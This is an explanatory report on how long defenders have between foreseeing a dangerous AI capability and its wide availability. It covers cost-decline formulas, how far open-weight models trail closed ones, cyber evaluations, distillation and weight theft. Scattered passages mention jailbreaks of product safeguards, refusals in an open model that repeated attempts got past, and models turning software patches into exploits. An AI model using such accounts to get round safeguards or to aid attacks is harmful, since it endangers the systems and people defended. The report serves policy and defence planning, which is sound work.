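# Preparing for dangerous AI capabilities before they become widely available

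## What is the interval between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its wide availability?

An adaptation buffer is the time between when observers can clearly foresee a dangerous AI capability and when that capability is widely available. A dangerous capability is a skill of an AI model that a person could use to cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or guiding someone without laboratory training through making a pathogen. The first model with such a skill tends to be expensive and held by one company, and cheaper equivalents come later. In the meantime, the people who run grids, hospitals and software projects have a chance to prepare.

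Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, introduced the term in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepted that more capable models could help terrorists and criminals do enormous damage, but she rejected the usual remedy of nonproliferation, which means keeping a capability from spreading by controlling chips, models or users. She expected nonproliferation to fail as a permanent policy against misuse and to become oppressive in the process. She proposed using the limited time before a capability spreads to build defences instead.

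### Where the count starts and where it ends

Toner describes the buffer in two slightly different ways. In one sentence, it is the gap between frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and models that have already spread. Elsewhere, she starts it at a "clear forecast of capability", which can come before any model has the skill. Her argument depends on the earlier start. She names two ways to lengthen the buffer, delaying wide availability and getting better at forecasting specific capabilities, and better forecasting would not lengthen a gap that opens only once a frontier model exists.

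Toner does not specify how clear a forecast has to be. Her one example is the safety documentation for Deep Research, a research-assistant product, in which OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. A clear forecast therefore seems to mean one that names a capability and is backed by measurements, rather than a general expectation that AI will become more dangerous. Deciding whether a forecast is clear enough is still a matter of judgement, and two careful people could date the start of the same buffer many months apart.

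Other writers measure the interval from a later point. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, count from the first demonstration of a capability, as did Nathan Labenz in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with her. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) considers the time between a laboratory's disclosure of a capability to governments and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. Counting from a forecast or a demonstration can overstate the time available, because a water utility cannot prepare for a capability while knowledge of it stays inside a company. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry that without a duty to report, a developer that finds dangerous biological skills in its next model may hesitate to tell the government, and time for preparing defences will be lost.

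The interval ends when the capability is widely available, meaning that people without special resources can obtain and use it and no provider can refuse or withdraw it. Both conditions depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can still update its filters, watch for abuse, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). A developer that releases open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, permanently gives up that control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

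The buffer ends when the capability first becomes widely available, whichever model provides it. Even if one company withholds its model, people may get a substitute, meaning an adequate version of the same capability, through a rival's release, theft or independent development.

### Six stages, and an invented timeline

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the demonstration of a capability from its deployment and from the social changes that follow, three stages that public discussion often treats as one event. It recommends that security policy respond to the demonstration, because a model that can help design pathogens is a concern even before anyone sells it. A finer division is useful for analyzing the buffer, because different people gain access at different steps.

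First, observers foresee the capability. Then a laboratory demonstrates it, usually in a test of a model that nobody outside can use. The developer may then give selected users access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, when it gave a small group of organisations Mythos, its most capable model for finding software weaknesses. Giving defenders a model before its wider release is called defender-first access.

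The next stage is sale to the public with safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or divert harmful requests. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, requests that triggered the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 went to an older model. On June 12, 2026, Amazon warned the White House of a jailbreak, a way to bypass those safeguards. The White House imposed export controls, and Anthropic pulled both Fable and Mythos. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. A product that a company can take away from every customer is not yet widely available in the sense above.

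A capability may be available enough to do harm before it is widely available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes developers distributing biological and chemical capabilities behind safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system on top of Claude Code, a commercial coding product. Once a capability is widely available, nobody can switch it off any more.

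The fifth stage is downloadable weights. The open-weight lag is how long the best downloadable models trail the best closed models on a given measure. The *Singapore Consensus* puts it at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the added risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The sixth stage, cheap to run, begins when an ordinary computer can run a model with the capability. Its date is the hardest of the six to determine, because anyone with some money and skill can reach this stage earlier by renting computers.

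The length of the interval depends heavily on which stages it is measured between, as an invented example shows. Suppose the capability is guiding a novice through an attack on a water utility's control system. In month 0, test results make it clearly foreseeable. A laboratory demonstrates it in month 8, selected defenders receive the model in month 10, and the public can buy it with safeguards in month 13. In month 20, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and by month 30 they run on a home computer. The numbers of months between these stages are as follows.

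| Start of the count (invented figures) | Until public sale with safeguards, month 13 | Until anyone can download it, month 20 | Until it is cheap to run, month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly foreseen, month 0 | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| Demonstrated in a laboratory, month 8 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Open to selected users, month 10 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

The same history yields an interval of anywhere from 3 to 30 months, depending on which events mark its start and end. Suppose the utility needs 18 months to rebuild its control system. If it begins at the forecast, it finishes two months before the weights are released. If it waits for the demonstration, it finishes in month 26, six months after attackers who can afford a server gain the capability and four months before other attackers do. If the developer says nothing until the product goes on sale, the utility has only 7 months before the weights are released,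 even though 30 months separate the forecast from cheap use.

The right way to count the interval therefore depends on the attacker and on how long the defence takes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that defenders of important software may have needed only a few weeks' lead in the Mythos case, whereas vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. For slow defences, the interval has to be counted from the forecast, because any later starting point leaves too little time.

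The stages can also coincide. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) examines improvements that need no new model. Some come from scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools, divide up a task and check its own work. Others come from using more computing power while the model works on an answer. In one example, a new technique of the second kind brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If a technique like that gave a dangerous skill to a model already downloaded onto thousands of computers, the skill would be widely available the day it was demonstrated, and there would be time to prepare only if someone had foreseen it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve, and many of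 the best-known gains did involve models at or near the frontier. They reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest achievable level stays the same.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether a policy of restriction can last depends on its target. Toner distinguishes two kinds. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, whatever they can do. A government has this kind of target if it wants to know how fast AI is advancing or to limit how many players can train the most advanced models. Such a target stays manageable because frontier training takes enormous computing clusters that few organisations can build. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, and the cost of reaching that level falls over time.

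Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a "Capability X" to illustrate how capabilities spread. The largest investor attains it first. As training becomes more efficient, a developer with a moderate budget attains it too, and by then the largest investor has something considerably better. The largest investor may never lose its lead, but efforts to keep Capability X out of circulation have begun to fail once the second developer has it.

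Toner compares the problem to controlling uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation works tolerably well because a bomb takes a large quantity of highly enriched uranium and specialised plants to enrich it. If bombs needed less uranium every year, the controls would become both more invasive and less effective, with inspections extending from enrichment plants to farms, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

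Misuse by small groups belongs with the fixed targets because a group needs only a model good enough for its purpose. The release of a better model does not make the old one less useful for attacking a water plant that has not changed. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly defines its danger thresholds by whether access to a model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools".

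One reply is that the frontier still matters, because defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have only older ones. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one way of using the buffer. But defenders' use of newer models does not by itself change the capability attackers need, which changes only when the world they are attacking changes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects its thresholds to shift over time because the surrounding infrastructure is adapting. The capability needed for an attack is therefore fixed only for a given state of the defences, and the purpose of the buffer is to strengthen those defences.

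### Acting on the model and acting on everything else

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offered a framework for this a year before Toner's essay. It breaks the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Capability-modifying measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or releasing it gradually, act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three and takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them. "Preparation" and "resilience" often mean much the same as adaptation, although the paper uses "resilience" only for a society's capacity to adapt.

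*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter companion essay, uses cars as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept rising, partly because of seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate all three with one example. In it, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients), hoping to break into an arms manufacturer and sell its secrets to a foreign state.

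- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company could make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find.
- Defence accepts that the messages will arrive and lowers the chance that they succeed, for instance by training employees to recognise them.
- Remedy accepts that the break-in succeeds and limits the damage. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what he has bought.

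Remedies have to be prepared before the harm occurs. Decoys must be on the server before the thief gets in, and hospitals must have backup power, another of their examples, before they need it. All three kinds of adaptation require work during the buffer.

Capability-modifying measures, by contrast, are meant to influence when the buffer ends. Bernardi and colleagues expect them to weaken as more and smaller actors become able to train advanced models. They make an exception, anticipating Toner's distinction, for controls on relative performance, which may stay feasible where controls on an absolute level do not. They recommend adaptation to complement these measures, not replace them. Defender-first access does not fit neatly into either category, because it restricts who gets a model so that other systems can be repaired sooner.

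### Misuse, and not loss of control

Toner applies the buffer only to people who misuse AI, and says explicitly that it does not carry over to systems that escape human control. She regards it as a variation on how societies have coped with earlier technologies that gave malicious people stronger tools, but societies have no experience with machines more capable than people. The buffer also assumes that the first holder of a capability is comparatively careful and that the danger comes later, from other users. If the frontier system itself is dangerous, the danger can arrive with the first copy, before the capability has spread.

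Even for misuse, she claims only that it is better to work on the buffer than on indefinite restriction. If several new threats came within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she would not think the chances were good.

The framework of Bernardi and colleagues covers more than Toner's buffer does. One of its worked examples is a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because it seems more efficient. They suggest adaptations such as limiting automation in high-stakes roles and requiring a human to approve certain decisions. Adaptation can help in this case because institutions make these choices over time and could still choose differently. That reasoning does not apply to a system that is already acting against its operators, and Toner's buffer gives no estimate in months for such a system.

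## How fast does a capability spread once it exists, and why?

A capability spreads in two main ways. Either training gets cheaper until people with smaller budgets can build their own model, or somebody who has already paid for the training publishes the model so that others don't have to pay for it again. Cheaper training alone would probably take years to bring a frontier capability within a small group's budget. In 2025 and 2026, published models matched earlier closed ones after three to ten months, depending on who measured and what they measured.

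### Why the same performance gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the paper that introduced Capability X, describes how a developer's investment in computing power becomes model performance. Hardware (*H*) converts an investment *i* into a number of arithmetic operations, and training algorithms (*A*) convert those operations into a model with performance *p*, so *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). Both conversions improve over time, so next year the same money buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces a better model.

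Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. The paper assumes that a capability, such as solving coding problems, appears once performance passes some threshold. Capabilities may appear abruptly even though performance rises smoothly, so a modest gain in efficiency can bring a new capability within someone's budget.

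Each improvement in hardware or algorithms lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. The improvement also raises the performance that a given investment can buy, which keeps the largest investor ahead. They call this the performance effect.

The largest investors can widen their lead by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The largest investors also now publish less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Secrecy slows the access effect, because smaller developers can then get a leader's improvement only through a leak, by hiring someone who knows it, or by rediscovering it themselves. A ceiling on useful performance, by contrast,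 helps smaller developers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders could improve very little and everyone else caught up.

The access effect determines how long defenders have to prepare for a given capability. Newer models will help defenders more in some fields than in others. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker predictor.

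### From a falling cost to a waiting time

The paper's model has directions but no speeds. Getting a waiting time out of it takes one more assumption, that the cost of reaching the capability falls by the same factor *g* every year. If the first developer pays *C*, then after *t* years the cost is *C* divided by *g* to the power *t*. An actor with a budget of *B* can afford the training once the cost has fallen to *B*, which happens after

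*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that first costs $100 million to train, the figure reported for GPT-4, and a group with $1 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, and ln(100) is about 4.6. If costs fall threefold each year, ln(3) is about 1.1, and the group waits 4.2 years. The table gives the wait for richer and poorer groups and for faster declines.

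| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a group with $10,000 waits only twice as long as one with $1 million. The yearly rate matters a great deal, and no single chart is enough to determine it.

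The threefold row has the best support in the figures that Pilz, Heim and Brown collected. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, which implies a factor of about 3.2 a year. Multiplying the gains from chips and algorithms gives a similar rate, about 3.6 a year. AI chips' computing power per dollar doubled roughly every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year, and the computation that image-classification algorithms needed halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5. Most of the speed comes from algorithms, since cheaper chips alone would take some 13 years to cut the cost a hundredfold.

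The factors of 6, 16 and 60 are assumptions, chosen to show how much a faster decline would change the answer. Comparisons between particular models can suggest rates in that range or far above it, which conflict with the slower figures.

Estimates differ partly because they cover different years and measure different things. Hernandez and Brown, cited by Pilz, Heim and Brown, found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of image classification performance by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, a factor of only 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the computation needed halved every nine months. Both results leave out the falling price of chips, so they understate how fast the cost in dollars falls.

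Comparing a follower with a leader produces a much bigger discrepancy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how much computation went into some of the models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142.0 after an estimated 33 trillion trillion operations. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from China, scored 142.2 with about 4 trillion trillion, or about an eighth of the computation. If that pace held for a year, the computation needed would fall several thousandfold, which is not believable as a rate of general technical progress. A comparison of two models cannot separate the possible reasons for the gap. The leader may have trained wastefully, the follower may have had better methods or borrowed from others' models, and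 both the scores and the estimates of computation are uncertain.

The price of running a model at a given level of skill can fall quickly. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two pairs of open and closed models of similar skill, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. That implies a fall of about 12- or 13-fold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents, a 45-fold fall. These are advertised prices, so they reflect profit margins and competition for customers as well as efficiency.

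For a group that must train its own model from published methods, the best-documented assumption is a factor of about three. Defence planners still have good reason to assume a higher one, because if they underestimate *g*, they will finish too late.

The formula also assumes that an actor's budget stays constant, whereas the largest investors have doubled their spending on training every two years. If the group with $1 million did the same, its wait at the threefold rate would drop from 4.2 years to 3.2. Large training runs also require skilled people and difficult engineering as well as money for computing, so the formula gives the earliest date for a given budget. Some dangerous tools may never have been expensive. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3. For a specialised biological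 model of that size, *C* is already close to what a small laboratory can spend, so the formula gives almost no wait.

### Skipping the cost of training

Once somebody publishes a model's weights, others can download it and pay only for the computers that run it, without spending the millions of dollars that training costs. In its July comparison, AISI tested models on a simulated corporate network and let each process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A full run cost roughly $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

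Attacking real software costs more, but still very little. Open-source developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the fixed version reaches users, and attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack takes effect after one click by the user.

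The wait ends as soon as the access effect reaches the next well-funded company that is willing to release its weights, even if it has not yet reached a small group with $1 million. Z.ai is such a company. Its market value had reached about $65 billion by July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For a developer of that size the ratio *C*/*B* may be small, and because the wait depends on the logarithm of that ratio, it may last only months. At the threefold rate, a developer with a little over half of what the leader first paid would wait six months.

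However, budgets cannot be the whole explanation. At the threefold rate, the eightfold gap in computation between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 should have taken almost two years to close, but it took three months.

Distillation is one way for developers to catch up faster than falling costs alone would allow. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains a cheaper model to reproduce them. This requires only customer access to the stronger model, not its weights, so selling access to a closed model can help rivals build substitutes. A company can prevent this by withholding the model from sale.

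It is less clear how much dangerous skill passes through distillation. A model trained on another's answers may learn to do well on questions like those it has seen without gaining the skills needed for long, difficult work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did poorly at building attacks on software. The test results alone cannot confirm this, because a model trained without distillation could have the same weakness.

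Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the capability without having to train a model or imitate one. Pilz, Heim and Brown name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A stolen model is exactly as capable as the original, and a thief could have it before the company has sold it to anyone. The thief's intended targets would then have no time left to prepare. Others may still have time, since a state that steals a model for its own use has little reason to share it, and the capability becomes widely available only if the thief publishes the weights or loses control of them.

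### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure an open-weight lag, an evaluator scores an open model and finds the first closed model that reached the same score. The lag is the time between the two models' releases.

Most of the published measurements come from three organisations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its findings since 2025. CAISI tests Chinese models against American ones, and AISI focuses on cyberattack skills. Two later figures come from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026).

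| Source and measure | Open models | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Leading open models | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general index | Leading open models since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, five subject areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 4 months |
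| AISI, cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, frontier scores | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

The choice of test questions accounts for a good part of the variation in estimates of the lag. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. When CAISI evaluated it in April 2026, the closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its nine tests before seeing any results, and developers could not have trained on two of them. V4 Pro was close to Claude Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead of it on public science and mathematics tests, but it scored 46% to Opus's 63%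 on a private test of abstract reasoning and 44% to 60% on an unpublished programming test.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model gets an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. Fitting all the results at once puts the models on one scale. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. CAISI's figure of eight months measures the gap between the best Chinese and the best American models. It is also the open-weight lag because V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, happened to be open-weight.

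If public tests overstate the ability of open models, indexes that rely on them will show lags that are too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests can err in the other direction, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

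Epoch AI's general lag has a different weakness because it is based on imprecise scores. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models of April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so their ranking is likely more certain than the intervals suggest. Still, the difference between a three-month lag and a four-month lag is too small to read as a trend.

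General scores can also hide large differences between skills. On a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind in September 2026. The buffer depends on the lag for the particular dangerous capability, and only cyberattack skills have several independent measurements of that lag.

In the most detailed of these, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months before. But only eight tasks were at the expert level, so the result is least certain for the most dangerous work.

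AISI also tested the models on long attacks. One, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore trailed by more on this exercise than the 4 to 7 months in AISI's headline. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it notes that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan.

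Open models are about 5.7 months behind the best closed models on offensive cyber work, according to a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study measured the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling time, open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can at any given time.

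The evidence does not settle whether the gap between closed and open models is closing. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a general gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch's estimate of the general lag, however, grew from three months to four. Epoch also put the cyber lag for GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months, longer than the four months CAISI found for the older GLM-5.2, although the two used different tests. A defender who sees a new cyber capability in a closed model could reasonably plan on about half a year before an open model matches it, and should have some defenses in place by the four-month mark.

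### What the lags leave out

These figures count from the release of a closed model, so they leave out the time the company had it beforehand. An open release can also come in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Measuring the lag to the announcement of such a model understates the time until the public can download it.

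Nobody can measure how long open models will take to match a capability until one of them does, so the latest lag figure always describes an earlier capability. GLM-5.3 appeared in August 2026, and its lag of six to seven months dates the capability it matched to January or February. That was before the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI cautions that its own figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. They may take longer to do so, which the past figures could not have shown.

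Attackers also cannot use closed models in the form that evaluators test. CAISI tested the capabilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. The open model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten trials of building attacks on software, and anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals that remain. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. An open model that is four months behind in skill may be more useful to a criminal than a closed one that blocks his requests, so the practical lag for misuse can be shorter than the measured lag.

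The software around a model changes the result as well. CAISI's evaluators ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in a simple standard scaffold to keep the comparison fair, but an attacker would look for whatever setup works best. Even omitting a short prompt that its developer recommends lowered GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10%. The amount of computing allowed matters far more. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them, which thousands of users can do after a release.

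A single cyber score also combines two skills that spread at different speeds: finding a flaw in a program, and exploiting it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to take control, often past several layers of protection. Open models have come much closer to the leading models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour trial on a third test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

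Government evaluators found the same pattern in other open models. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code, and awards points for each stage between crashing the program and running any code the attacker chooses. In CAISI's version, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, even though GLM-5.2 trailed by only about four months on CAISI's overall cyber measure. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by CAISI and AISI but was still well behind the leading American models on attacks.

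This difference mostly helps defenders, who need to find flaws to repair them, while attackers must also be able to exploit them. It does not protect software whose flaws are already public. GLM-5.3, an open model that is clearly behind in exploitation, produced the Firefox attacks Lee describes by working from repairs that showed where the flaws were.

Hardware further delays some attackers. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 235 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good home graphics card. CAISI rented data-centre processors to run GLM-5.2, even in a compressed version that needs half the memory of the original. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. An equally capable small model may therefore arrive several months after a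 large open one. An attacker who rents a server instead of waiting depends on a cloud provider. The provider could check who its customers are and cut off suspicious ones, as Pilz, Heim and Brown propose, but attackers can avoid that check once the same capability runs on a home computer.

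## How early can a dangerous capability be foreseen, and when must preparation start?

Work on defences that take a long time to build has to start from a forecast. Trends in past results can suggest a date years ahead. Developers learn what a new model can do by testing it around the time of release, and researchers learn many months later, from trials with human volunteers, whether it helps people in practice. Later evidence is usually better but leaves less time to act. Early warnings were misleading in both of the fields that evaluators have studied most closely. Cyberattack capabilities improved faster than the trend had suggested, and in biology, models scored highly on tests well before there was any clear sign that they helped novices in a laboratory.

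### Dating a capability from a trend

Trend extrapolation needs a measure that keeps rising as models improve. The usual one is the time horizon, the measure of task length that Lyptus Research used. AISI describes its own cyber version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute timed experts on more than a third of its hacking tasks and had experts estimate how long the rest would take. It then used the models' success rates to find the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

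If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a longer horizon *H* after

*t* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

months. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months, which would make the wait about 39 months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and the same calculation gives 23.

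Both forecasts greatly overestimated the wait. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 had done so on five of the six. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so starting from it makes the forecasts somewhat too long, but doubling the starting horizon would shorten them by only eight and five months, respectively.

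AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also derived a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software results of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Such checks show that the fit to past models is stable, but they cannot detect whether the next model will depart from the curve. Afterwards, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

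The test suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the newest models begin to fail. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. A capability can also jump without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had finished before.

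AISI's trend gave an early and correct warning that AI's hacking ability was rising fast. But it could not predict dates accurately enough to schedule a long project, and AISI itself says the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

### Biology: high scores, few finished viruses

Dangerous-capability tests give questions or tasks directly to the model. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such a score measures how well the model answers questions, but it doesn't show whether an untrained person could ask the right ones, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the correct procedure by hand.

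AI developers have had to decide on safeguards before knowing whether their models were dangerous. Several use capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that a company names in advance together with the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability. Both did so as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that its model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that its product could help a novice cause severe harm. Companies that act this way deliberately accept false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. However, they commit only to safeguards on their own products, so hospitals and vaccine makers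 are no better prepared unless somebody else acts on the warning.

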